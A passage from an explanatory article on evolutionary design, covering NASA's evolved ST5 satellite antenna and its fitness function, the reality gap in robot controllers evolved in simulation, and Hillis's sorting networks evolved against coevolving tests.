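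The antenna also had to match the impedance of its cable, because a poor match reflects part of the signal. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) measures this reflection, and a value of 1 means there is none. The limits were 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz and 1.5 at the receiving frequency of 7,209 MHz, so the antenna could reflect at most about 0.8 and 4 per cent of the power, respectively. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm wide and 15 cm high.

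NASA's contractor, a laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral. Lohn's group worked on the same problem independently.

### Encoding a bent wire

Each candidate was a short program for building an antenna out of wire. One command added a straight piece of a given length and thickness, and three others rotated the building direction about the x, y or z axis. Construction began at the end of a 4 mm wire that stood upright on the satellite. If several commands followed the same one, the wire branched.

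The program described only one arm, and the software completed the antenna with three copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Lohn and colleagues chose this four-armed form based on their experience with wire antennas, so the search covered no other form.

They ran a second search for antennas without branches, in which each candidate was a list of coordinates for the bends in the wire. Each search produced an antenna good enough to build and test.

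### The fitness function

The branching search multiplied three factors together, and a lower score was better:

F = matching factor × gain factor × outlier factor

The matching factor is the product of two adjusted VSWR values, one for each frequency. If the receiving VSWR is v, its adjusted value is:

- 1.1 if v is below 1.1
- v if v is between 1.1 and 1.25
- v + 2(v − 1.25) if v is above 1.25

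The transmitting VSWR followed the same rule, with 1.15 in place of 1.25. A candidate therefore gained nothing by lowering its VSWR below 1.1, and its score worsened three times as fast once its VSWR exceeded the upper threshold.

For the other two factors, the simulator calculated the gain every 5 degrees from 40° to 90° from the zenith and all the way round, which comes to about 800 directions:

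gain factor = 1 + 0.1 × (total shortfall below 0.5 dBic, over all these directions)

outlier factor = 1 + 0.1 × (number of directions with a gain below 0.01 dBic)

A candidate that met every target scored 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21, the best possible score.

These targets were all stricter than the mission's requirements. Lohn and colleagues set the gain target at 0.5 dBic instead of 0 to allow for errors in the simulation. The fitness function did not measure the gain at angles below 40°, because the mission had no requirement there.

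### Scoring the worst of several imperfect copies

Nobody can bend a wire to exactly the angle a design specifies, so the branching search simulated each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness. The design's fitness was the worst score among these copies. This applied worst-case fitness to variations in the design itself, whereas Thompson's operational envelope varied the conditions around a fixed circuit.

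A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose two designs have enough gain in every direction and a transmitting VSWR below 1.1, so that each copy's score is 1.1 times its adjusted receiving VSWR. The evaluator simulates four copies of each:

| Design | Receiving VSWR of the four copies | Scores | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10, 1.10, 1.12, 1.52 | 1.21, 1.21, 1.23, 2.27 | 1.48 | 2.27 |
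| B | 1.30, 1.30, 1.32, 1.34 | 1.54, 1.54, 1.61, 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.67 |

Design A has the better mean, but one of its copies breaks the mission's limit of 1.5, while all four copies of design B stay within it. The worst-score rule therefore selects B, which is the sensible choice when the workshop will build only a few antennas and each has to work.

The rule can still miss a fault. If one in ten built antennas would fail, four random copies would all pass about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). But a design's descendants face new random changes, so the rule is likely to catch a fragile lineage eventually. Lohn and colleagues do not give the number of copies or the size of the changes, so it is hard to say how strict their version was.

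They do report that antennas evolved with these random changes tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, which is a useful side effect. This makes physical sense because an antenna's behaviour depends on its dimensions relative to the wavelength, so changing its shape slightly is a little like changing the frequency.

### A new orbit and a blind spot

The satellites were supposed to travel as secondary cargo on another mission's rocket, but no suitable launch was available. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004), in *Space Technology 5*, explain that NASA switched to a small rocket of its own, which could not reach the planned orbit. The new orbit passed near the poles at heights between 300 and 4,500 km. McMurdo in Antarctica was the ground station with the best view of it, but its 10-metre dish collects less than a tenth as much signal as the 34-metre dishes in the original plan.

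The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from the zenith. The first evolved antenna was already in flight-qualification tests, and it did not meet this requirement. In a paper written after the launch, Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the antenna's symmetry produced a null (a direction with no signal) at the zenith.

A four-armed antenna looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so its field must also be the same. The field straight ahead points sideways, so the turn would change its direction unless the field there were zero. Every antenna the first search could build therefore had this null, however its arm was bent. Running that search for longer or changing only its fitness function could not have removed it.

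Lohn and colleagues had disclosed the null in 2003. They reported that the antenna's gain fell steeply below 20° and said this was acceptable because the mission did not require those angles.

The contractor's helix had a sharp dip at the zenith too. According to Carlisle and colleagues, it had plenty of signal to spare with the 34-metre dishes but would not have performed acceptably with the dish at McMurdo. NASA had planned to fly the evolved antenna on one or two of the satellites, as a backup and a demonstration. Because the group could redesign it quickly and had not yet built the flight copies, NASA decided to adapt it to the new orbit and put it on all three satellites.

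### Evolving the second antenna

The group replaced the four arms with one, which removed the symmetry. They also banned branches, because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough. Scoring each design by the worst of several imperfect copies had evidently not made the first one easy to manufacture.

The new fitness function covered every angle from 0° to 90°, with a target and weight for each. From 0° to 80°, the target was 2 dBic. The penalty was one point for each decibel below the target down to 0 dBic, and three points for each decibel below that. For example, a gain of −1 dBic received a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5 points. The function then multiplied the penalty by the weight for that angle. At the receiving frequency, the weight was 0.1 from 0° to 35° and 1 from 40° to 80°, so the function penalized the same shortfall ten times as heavily at the angles that mattered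 most. Near the horizon, at 85° and 90°, both the target and the weight were lower.

A candidate that barely met the new requirement, with −5 dBic at 20°, would still have received a 17-point penalty before weighting. The scoring therefore continued to favor higher gain near the zenith, well beyond the minimum.

The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so a gain that varied around the antenna would make the signal rise and fall. The group therefore replaced the outlier factor with one based on the standard deviation of the gain at each angle from the zenith, but kept the matching factor.

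The redesign took about four weeks. Computing was probably a small part of that, since the original design took about 10 hours to compute, according to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews.

It is unclear whether the search for the second antenna also used the worst-score rule. Linden and colleagues don't mention it in their account of the redesign. A bibliographer's note on Hornby, Lohn and Linden's 2011 paper, *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, lists the rule but not which searches used it.

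### Simulation against measurement

To save time, the original search simulated each antenna on an infinitely wide metal surface. The top of the real satellite was only about 54 cm across, and its edges affected the signal. The group therefore simulated the best designs again on a surface of the right size and shape, then built prototypes and measured them in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes.

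Lohn and colleagues describe their first antenna as fully compliant with the requirements, but its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once this was corrected. They may well have been right, but their claim of VSWR compliance rested on that prediction. Linden and colleagues report that the second antenna, the one that flew, met the revised requirements in chamber tests.

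They also measured pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite. Two helices had an efficiency of 38 per cent, two evolved antennas had 93 per cent, and one of each, the combination flown on each satellite, had 80 per cent. Carlisle and colleagues say the evolved antenna was highly efficient because it needed no matching network, the set of extra components that connected the helix to its cable.

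The comparison with the helix is not entirely fair. NASA's managers had accepted a helix that did not strictly meet the original gain requirement because it gave a stronger signal near the horizon, which they also wanted. The contractor had designed the helix for the old orbit, while the evolved antenna that flew was designed for the new one. Lohn's group called the first evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix in a 2008 article, but wrote in a 2011 article that these antennas outperformed it. The evolved design took less work, an estimated three person-months to the first prototype, compared with five for the helix.

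### Performance in orbit

Carlisle and Webb report in *Space Technology 5* that the mission used the evolved antennas extensively and that they "performed very well". In its press release at the end of the mission, NASA called the performance of the transponders and both kinds of antenna flawless.

Neither source gives the gain measured in orbit. Carlisle and Webb drew on a longer technical report, which NASA releases only to US persons who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The public evidence therefore shows that the antennas worked for three months, but not how closely their performance in space matched the simulation.

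### Why the design held up

Physicists understand how radio waves interact with a metal wire well enough for a simulator to predict an antenna's behaviour from its shape, but no simulation reproduced the behaviour of Thompson's circuit. Linden and colleagues conclude that evolutionary design can be useful wherever engineers have a fast, accurate simulator. They support this with a second antenna, evolved for a communications satellite, whose laboratory measurements largely agreed with the simulation.

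The simulator was accurate enough to calculate the first antenna's null at the zenith, but the fitness function never used the gain there. The second antenna did better because the engineers could state the new requirement as a few numbers, covering two frequencies and a range of angles. Gain also changes fairly gradually with angle, so a calculation every 5 degrees is a reasonable guide to the angles in between. It is much harder to list the conditions for a robot that has to walk over any ground it meets, or to know that the tested conditions represent the rest.

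The fitness function also did not measure whether a thin bent wire would survive a rocket launch. NASA tested for this by exposing the satellites to vibration, shock, and heat and cold in a vacuum. Engineers could have rejected an antenna that failed on the ground, and each satellite also had a conventional antenna. Engineers have no such chance to catch problems the fitness evaluation did not cover when a design's first full test is its actual use.

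NASA also knew about the new orbit two years before the launch, which left plenty of time for a four-week redesign. If the satellites had reached the new orbit with the first antenna, its good results on the original tests would not have helped them communicate with McMurdo from directly overhead.

The group ran many searches and built the best designs, but it did not measure what share of runs produced an antenna that met the requirements, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed.

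## Robot controllers evolved in simulation

A simulator could predict the satellite antenna's behaviour from little more than the shape of its wire. A mobile robot is much harder to simulate, because its wheels slip, its sensors give noisy readings and its battery runs down. Researchers often evolve robot controllers in simulation anyway, and many of these controllers do worse on the physical robot, a loss of performance that roboticists call the reality gap. Several groups have found ways to reduce it, and some controllers have worked almost as well on the physical robot as in simulation.

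### Why researchers use simulators

Evolving a controller on a real robot is slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which 100 generations of a simple collision-avoidance task took 65 hours. Two of Jakobi's own searches would have taken about 17 months and three years of continuous robot time, but in simulation they took about 4 and 12 hours, respectively. Real robots also break down, need constant power and have to return to a starting position before every trial.

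The drawback of simulation is that any error in the simulator is present in every trial, so a controller can come to rely on it, just as the networks in the food-and-poison experiment relied on an order of presentation that never changed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), gives the example of batteries, which simulators rarely model. On a real robot, a sudden demand for power lowers the battery's voltage, which reduces the motors' torque. Suppose a simulated robot travels further with violent kicks that only an ideal battery could power than with gentle steps. Selection would then keep the kicking gait, which may stumble on a real robot.

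Simulator errors help some candidates more than others, and selection favours the candidates they help. *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) suggests that the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly. If so, the simulator probably overestimates the performance of the winning controller, and a more thorough search could widen the reality gap.

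### Three noise levels on a Khepera robot

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much random noise a simulator should include. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They fitted a mathematical model of the robot to measurements of the real one and recorded how much the real sensors and motors fluctuated.

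They then evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. For each task they ran five searches with no noise, five with the noise level they had measured and five with double that level. Each fitness evaluation consisted of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. Finally, they loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and gave each a mark out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. They also marked how well each controller performed in repeated simulated tests. The averages were:

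| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Controllers evolved with the measured noise level matched reality best on average in both tasks. The evidence is only suggestive, because each average covers just five controllers and the researchers awarded the marks themselves. Individual scores also overlapped. One lamp-seeker evolved without noise scored 8 for its match with reality, higher than two evolved with the measured noise level, which each scored 6.

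A controller can behave the same way on the real robot as in simulation and still be mediocre. The only controller that scored a perfect 10 for this match scored 5 for quality.

A controller can come to depend on the wrong amount of noise in its simulation. One controller, evolved without noise to avoid obstacles, turned exactly 90 degrees every time, which took the simulated robot round and round the room without a collision. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route. The controller ignored the sensors on one side, and the robot hit objects.

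The other failure was a lamp-seeker evolved with double noise. It used one light sensor on each side, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit. Their readings were too low to drive the robot forwards unless noise raised both of them. This happened regularly in the simulator, but the real world had too little noise. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. Simulating more noise than the real robot has therefore does not guarantee that a controller will work on it.

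Jakobi and colleagues concluded that controllers evolved in a carefully built simulator can behave almost identically in reality, at least for simple interactions. They noted that the Khepera, with its very accurate motors, was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

In earlier work, Stefano Nolfi and colleagues evolved controllers for a Khepera robot in simulation. The controllers performed badly when transferred to the real robot but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on it. Thompson's circuits also recovered with further evolution after he moved them to a new region of the chip.

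### The radical envelope of noise

Measuring every property of a more complicated robot would take a lot of work, and the resulting simulator might be too slow to be useful. In a 1997 paper, Jakobi proposed evolving reliable controllers in a crude simulator by ensuring that no controller can succeed if it depends on the simulator's inaccurate parts.

He divides a simulator's contents into two groups. The base set consists of the interactions between robot and environment that the designer has chosen to model, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands and how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. It has to be sufficient for the task. Everything else is an implementation aspect, an arbitrary detail included only because the simulator needs some value to run.

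Jakobi gives two conditions that together are sufficient for a controller to transfer:

- The controller is *base set exclusive*, meaning that its behaviour depends on the base set and on nothing else in the simulator.
- The controller is *base set robust*, meaning that it still works despite the differences between the simulated base set and the real one.

His method has three steps, intended to make evolution produce controllers that meet both conditions:

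1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behaviour, and build a simulator around it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by so much that a controller that uses any of them will be unreliable.
3. Vary the base set at random from trial to trial as well, but only by enough to cover the simulator's likely errors.

A candidate's fitness is its average score over several trials. A controller that exploits an implementation aspect may do well in one trial, but it will do badly in others and lose to a controller that does well in all of them.

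The conditions have to vary between trials. If the simulator adds the same heavy noise throughout every trial, a controller can evolve to rely on it, as the lamp-seeker did. If some trials are noisy and others are quiet, a controller that needs the noise will fail in the quiet ones.

Jakobi also changed the criterion for success. In the 1995 experiments, he and his colleagues had asked whether the robot's real behaviour resembled its simulated behaviour. He now asked only whether the real robot performed the task reliably. A simulator can meet this criterion even if it is not much like the real world.

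### A maze built from two corridors

Jakobi first tried the method on a memory task. A Khepera travelled down the stem of a T-shaped maze and passed a light on its left or right. At the junction, it had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The score was the distance travelled plus a 100-point bonus for turning correctly, so a controller that always turned left would earn the bonus only about half the time.

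The simulator modelled only an endless straight corridor, with no T-junction, because the infrared sensors detect nothing beyond about 8 cm and most of the maze looks like a straight corridor at that range. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. The robot then faced a wall with open space on either side, as it would at a real junction.

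In the simulation, a continuous wall stood behind the robot where the real maze would have an opening. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that wall as an implementation aspect, meaning a feature of the simulation with no basis in reality. He made them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a reliable controller had to ignore them.

He also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 cm, the length of the first corridor from 40 to 60 cm and the robot's starting angle by up to 22.5 degrees either way. For the base set, he made the robot veer slightly to one side by a different amount in each trial, and he changed the distance at which the infrared sensors detected a wall.

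Jakobi loaded one evolved controller onto a real Khepera robot and ran 60 trials in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even in the 20 trials in the 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any corridor in the simulation.

### A triangle under flashing lights

The second experiment used a camera robot that hung from an overhead frame at the University of Sussex. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square next to it. Other researchers had already evolved controllers for this task on the robot itself, which took about 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80 per cent reliable under certain lighting but failed if someone opened the blinds. They failed completely when the researchers switched on lamps flashing at different frequencies.

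Jakobi's simulator gave a camera pixel a brightness between 0 and 13 if it was aimed at the black wall, and 14 or 15 if it was aimed at a white shape, without modelling the lighting. How the values arose within those ranges was an implementation aspect. They flickered over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in others. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could take any value, so they were useless to a controller.

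The real machine also had a slightly warped mirror and loose drive belts, so Jakobi varied the camera angle, the positions of the shapes' corners and the robot's momentum between trials.

Jakobi then tested one evolved controller 200 times on the real machine under the flashing lights, and it succeeded 195 times. One of the five failures occurred while he was polishing the rails and blocking the light. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no apparent reason. In the other three, it missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

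A controller evolved in a very crude simulator worked under conditions in which controllers evolved on the real robot had failed. Testing on the physical robot had exposed the earlier controllers to real optics and motors but only a narrow range of lighting, which shows that physical tests can also omit conditions.

The comparison is imperfect because Jakobi also used a different type of neural network. He first tried the earlier researchers' design, but it never produced a reliable controller in his more variable simulator.

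### What the designer has to know

Jakobi hypothesised that with enough variation of the right kind, it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete a simulator is. This demands a lot of the designer, who has to choose a sufficient base set, estimate how wrong the model of it might be and find every implementation aspect. Jakobi calls finding the implementation aspects the most difficult part of making them unreliable, because many are accidental by-products of modelling and hard to spot.

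If the designer varies too much, or leaves out something the task requires, no reliable controller evolves, so the mistake is obvious before anyone tests the controller on a robot. But if the designer overlooks an implementation aspect, it stays the same in every trial, and a controller can use it without losing fitness. That mistake will show up only on the real robot, and perhaps only under particular conditions.

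Simulators commonly gave each sensor independent noise, for example, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that errors can occur together in groups of real sensors. She built a noise model that mixed shared and independent errors, and controllers evolved with it transferred better to real robots.

For example, a controller might average the readings of eight sensors. If their errors are independent and equally large, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but it doesn't help when all eight sensors err by the same amount at the same time. However widely a designer varied the amount of noise between trials, the trials would not expose this weakness, because the errors would be independent in every one.

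Jakobi's two successes show that the method can work when a designer knows the robot well. But each real test used a single controller, so the results do not show how often controllers that work reliably in such a simulator will also work on the real robot. Jakobi had also seen the warped mirror and the loose belts before he decided what to vary.

Even when the designer makes no mistakes, a controller evolved this way can use only the features that someone thought to model. This rules out surprising uses of physics like those in Thompson's tone discriminator. Thompson's plan to test each circuit on several physical chips also relied on variation, but it let evolution use any physical effect that all the chips shared.

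### Using a few real trials to guide the search

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux took a different approach, which does not require the designer to know where the simulator is wrong. Controllers still evolve in simulation, but the researchers also test a few of them on the real robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from the simulated behaviour. To estimate which simulated behaviours can be trusted, they use these measurements to build a model that predicts the difference for all the other controllers.

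Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) call this model the transferability function in *Crossing the Reality Gap*. It takes a description of a solution and returns a score for how well the simulation is likely to match reality. The search then has two objectives, high fitness in simulation and low predicted disparity between simulation and reality.

The search needs both objectives. Suppose gait A covers 1.5 metres in simulation but 0.4 in reality, gait B covers 1.1 metres in simulation and 1.0 in reality, and gait C stands still in both. A search for simulated distance alone would pick A, while a search for the smallest disparity alone would pick C, because a robot that does nothing is easy to simulate correctly. A search with both objectives keeps all three, since none beats another on both, and the engineer can then choose B as the best compromise.

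Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) applied the method to a real four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. In a fuller 2013 paper, they also applied it to navigation with a small wheeled robot, and reported that only about ten experiments on each physical robot were needed to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

Later projects used the idea on other walking robots. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) describes a search that used it to collect many different gaits in one run. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*.

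Ten trials cannot cover every behaviour a robot might show, so the method has to extrapolate from them. This works if behaviours that are similar in simulation differ from reality by similar amounts. It is less reliable if a slight change in gait can make a foot slip instead of grip. The trials also use only one robot on one floor, so they provide no direct evidence about how the controller will perform on a wet floor or after the robot's joints have worn. If every fast gait involves physics that the simulator gets wrong, the method will steer the search towards slower gaits.

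### Neural networks and fixed modules in robot swarms

Another way to stop a search from exploiting a simulator is to restrict what it can build. Francesca, Birattari and colleagues tried this with swarms of small wheeled robots. Their software assembled each controller from a fixed set of hand-written behaviours, such as moving towards a light or away from other robots, and rules for switching between them. They compared these controllers with neural networks that an evolutionary algorithm had tuned without this restriction.

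In simulation, the neural networks could outperform controllers built from a few sensible parts, but they could then do worse on the real robots. Francesca and colleagues explain this by a familiar trade-off in machine learning. The neural networks are more flexible, so they can fit the details of their training conditions more closely, including the simulator's errors.

Because of this reversal, a team that compared the two methods only in simulation would have picked the worse one for its robots. Neural networks can transfer very well, however, as Jakobi's did. Fixed modules also depend on the skill of the person who wrote them, and they can produce only the behaviours that some combination of them allows.

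### How many trials, and how often to change them

Every method that varies conditions needs extra trials, which use computing time that could have gone into testing other candidates. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018) measured this trade-off in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, using only simulations.

The main task was to balance two hinged poles, one twice as long as the other, on a moving cart. A neural network pushed the cart left or right for up to 1,000 time steps. The network's score was the fraction of those steps for which it kept the cart on its track and both poles nearly upright. Conditions differed in the starting positions and speeds of the cart and poles.

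Every search had the same budget of 32 million trials. The researchers judged the best candidate from each generation on a separate set of 500 random starts and reported the score of the winner. They repeated each experiment 40 times with each of five algorithms. When the search drew new starts every generation, three of the algorithms had these average scores:

| Algorithm | 1 trial per candidate | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
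|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.087 | 0.508 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.517 |
| CMA-ES | 0.125 | 0.413 | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.412 |
| Stochastic steady state | 0.099 | 0.213 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.088 |

A single trial per candidate was far too few for any of them, because a candidate could win with an easy start. A thousand trials were too many, because although they gave a very accurate score, they left budget for at most 32,000 candidates, compared with 640,000 at 50 trials each. Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that about 50 trials are enough on this task, and that the best number would probably rise with a larger budget.

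They also tested how often to replace the starts, using 20 trials per candidate:

| Algorithm | Same starts throughout | New starts every 25 generations | New starts every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
| Stochastic steady state | 0.043 | 0.332 | 0.151 |

The stochastic steady state algorithm mutates individual controllers and keeps the best. When it used the same 20 starts throughout, its controllers kept the poles up for only about 4 per cent of the time from new starts. Replacing the starts stops the search from repeatedly favouring the same specialists. But replacing them every generation adds a good deal of luck to selection, and two of these three algorithms did better when the starts changed more slowly. Within a generation, every candidate had the same starts, so none could win just by drawing easier ones.

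Of the other two algorithms, sNES improved steadily as the starts changed more often, while NEAT scored below 0.2 on every schedule.

CMA-ES and xNES search for a good region of controllers instead of a single good controller. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that this may favour networks that tolerate small changes to their connections, and that such networks may also tolerate changes in the environment. Piszcz and Soule mentioned the same link between genetic and environmental robustness. This explanation would fit the results, but the experiment did not isolate the effect.

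The researchers apparently used the same 500 starts both to choose each winner and to report its score, which would make the scores slightly better than they should be. This is unlikely to explain the large differences in the tables.

In a second task, the networks learned to drive a simulated racing car from random starting points on a circuit. Three trials per candidate were enough to evolve a driver that covered 5,078 metres in the allotted time, compared with 4,659 metres for the best hand-written driver supplied with the simulator. But the evaluation used only one car and one circuit, so the result shows that the driver can handle different starting points, not that it can handle a new track.

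In *Evolving Shepherding Behavior with Genetic Programming Algorithms*, Brulé, Fung and colleagues (2016) evolved rules for simulated sheepdogs and tested them outside the conditions in which they had evolved. One early rule once got 15 of 20 sheep into the pen by scattering the flock so that it regrouped inside. This depended on a particular arrangement of sheep, and over 10,000 random starts the rule did no better than a dog that moved at random.

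Brulé and colleagues scored each rule by its average over ten simulations with random starts, and later generations did much better. The best rule for one dog captured 74 per cent of the sheep on average, compared with 64 per cent for a hand-written one-dog rule. The best rule for three dogs captured 78 per cent. It also remained reasonably effective with 5 or 100 sheep, with faster sheep, with sheep that clustered less and with a different starting area, although it had not evolved under any of these conditions. Random starts were apparently enough to produce a fairly general strategy.

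Pinville, Koos and colleagues point out in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that evolved controllers are not guaranteed to work under conditions that were not tested during evolution. They distinguish robustness to conditions close to the tested ones from broader generalisation, which they say most work in the field does not address.

### Transfer from simulation in 2025 and 2026

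Controllers trained in simulation now do demanding jobs in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues report four-legged robots that walk robustly over difficult ground, robot arms that assemble parts, and racing drones that have beaten human champions. Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary algorithms. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error according to a reward. Both methods face much the same problem when a controller moves from simulation to a real robot, because both can exploit errors in the simulator.

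Modern simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, so engineers can quickly test each controller under many conditions. The survey's recommended procedure combines several older ideas. Engineers first measure the real robot and correct the simulator where they can. They then train the controller to cope with the remaining errors, for example by domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings much as Jakobi did. Finally, they test the controller on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again.

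Aljalbout and colleagues say that a simulation cannot copy reality exactly and does not need to, since a robust controller can tolerate some differences. But they list many likely differences, including friction, flexible parts, worn gears, delays in motors and communications, camera distortion, and safety mechanisms that exist only on the real machine. Contact between objects, soft materials and realistic camera images remain especially hard to simulate. No designer could vary all of these properly, so a final test on the robot is still essential.

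*Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) examines pairs of simulated robots in which a signal and the response to it had evolved together. When the controllers were moved from a flat simulator to a three-dimensional one with contact and friction, the behaviour persisted but its function transferred only in part. No physical robot was involved, so a change of simulator alone can cause this kind of loss.

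*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) studies a similar move, from a simulator without realistic physics to one with friction, collisions and inertia. It also cautions that an evolved signal may not do what an observer would assume. Two robots could therefore keep signalling and responding after a transfer even though the exchange no longer helped them. One way to check would be to switch off the signal and see whether their score falls.

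## Sorting networks evolved against evolving tests

In the robot experiments, people chose which conditions to vary, so the tests left out any condition that nobody thought of. In coevolution, a second search chooses some of the tests. They evolve alongside the solutions, and a test scores well when it makes a solution fail. Hillis (1990) tried this on sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* and found shorter networks with evolving tests than without them. Unlike Thompson's circuit and the robot controllers, a sorting network can be proved correct with a finite set of tests.

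### Sorting four numbers in five steps

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the items at two particular positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Because the steps don't depend on the results of earlier comparisons, a network is fairly easy to build as a circuit.

Parberry, in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification*, describes a network that sorts four items with five steps in three rounds:

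1. Compare positions 1 and 2, and positions 3 and 4.
2. Compare positions 1 and 3, and positions 2 and 4.
3. Compare positions 2 and 3.

The first round orders each pair. The second moves the smallest item to position 1 and the largest to position 4, and the third orders the two in the middle. The list 4 2 3 1 becomes 2 4 1 3, then 1 3 2 4, then 1 2 3 4. Without the third round, the network would leave this list at 1 3 2 4 and get 16 of the 24 possible orders of four items wrong.

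### The zero-one principle

Sixteen different items can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, but a network that correctly sorts all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of sixteen zeros and ones will sort every list of sixteen items. *Sorting Networks* (Har-Peled, 2023) gives a short proof of this result, called the zero-one principle.

Suppose a network gets some list wrong and leaves a larger item ahead of a smaller item, a. If we replace a and everything below it with 0, and everything above it with 1, the replacement never reverses the order of two items. A compare-and-swap step depends only on which item is larger, so when the network runs on the new list, each 0 or 1 ends up where the item it replaced did. The network therefore leaves a 1 ahead of a 0 and fails on a list of zeros and ones too. This means a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list.

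For example, the four-item network without its last step turns 4 2 3 1 into 1 3 2 4, with the 3 ahead of the 2. Replacing 1 and 2 with 0, and 3 and 4 with 1, in the input gives 1 0 1 0, which the faulty network turns into 0 1 0 1.

Of the 65,536 zero-one lists, 17 are already in order and no network can put them out of order, so 65,519 tests are enough. None of these tests can be left out. Parberry reports that for every unsorted zero-one list, some network fails on that list and sorts all the others.

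Such a network can be much worse than its score suggests. A network that fails only on the list of fifteen ones followed by a zero passes more than 99.99 per cent of the zero-one tests. But it missorts every list whose smallest item comes last, which is one in sixteen of all possible orders.

Larger networks soon become impractical to check this way. A 64-item network would take about 585 years to check at a billion lists a second. Parberry also proves that checking sorting networks is co-NP complete, which makes it very unlikely that anyone will find a method that is fast for every network.

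### Why most tasks have no such shortcut

Panait and Luke (2003), in *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs*, cite sorting networks as a case where testing a small set of inputs is provably sufficient. They add that in many other cases reducing the set of inputs is impossible, hard to do, or still leaves too many to test.

The proof works because every candidate consists only of compare-and-swap steps. An ordinary sorting program can include other steps, so it could sort every list correctly except those that contain the number 7 and still pass all 65,536 zero-one tests. For a walking robot, nobody knows of a finite set of floors on which success would guarantee success on all the others.

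Even for a sorting network, the guarantee covers only the sequence of steps, so a chip running them could still fail when it overheats.

### Hillis's search without evolving tests

Designers want networks with as few steps as possible. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a 65-step network for sorting 16 items and conjectured that it was the shortest possible. Others found networks with 63 steps in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969 Green found one with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis began.

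Hillis used a population of 65,536 networks. Most of the best human designs begin with the same 32 steps, so he gave every network in the starting population those steps and set the rest at random. The search therefore began with more than half of a good design in place.

Each network carried two versions of each of 60 steps. If the two versions matched, the network performed the step once, and if they differed, it performed both. Networks could therefore have between 60 and 120 steps, and they became shorter as more of the paired versions matched. Because 60 steps was the minimum, the search could equal Green's network but not beat it.

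The networks occupied a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. Networks bred with near neighbours, and the offspring replaced their parents. In the first version of the experiment, a network's score was the share of randomly sampled lists it sorted correctly, and only the higher-scoring half of the population bred.

These searches ran for up to 5,000 generations but usually stopped improving early. One network, or a few with equal scores, spread across the grid. Where two kinds met, their offspring mostly failed to sort, and the boundaries between the two kinds did not move. Hillis noticed that after the first few generations almost every surviving network passed most of the tests, so the scores were little help in telling which networks were better.

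### Adding tests that evolve

Hillis then put a second population on the same grid. Each member was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same grid position failed to sort. The test groups bred and mutated as the networks did.

Suppose a network with a hidden fault spreads over part of the grid. A test group that happens to include a list the network can't sort will score well there and leave many descendants. Neighbours that can sort the list then replace the faulty network. Once they have, the list no longer earns points, and other tests spread instead. The search can thus find an omitted condition that no one had thought of.

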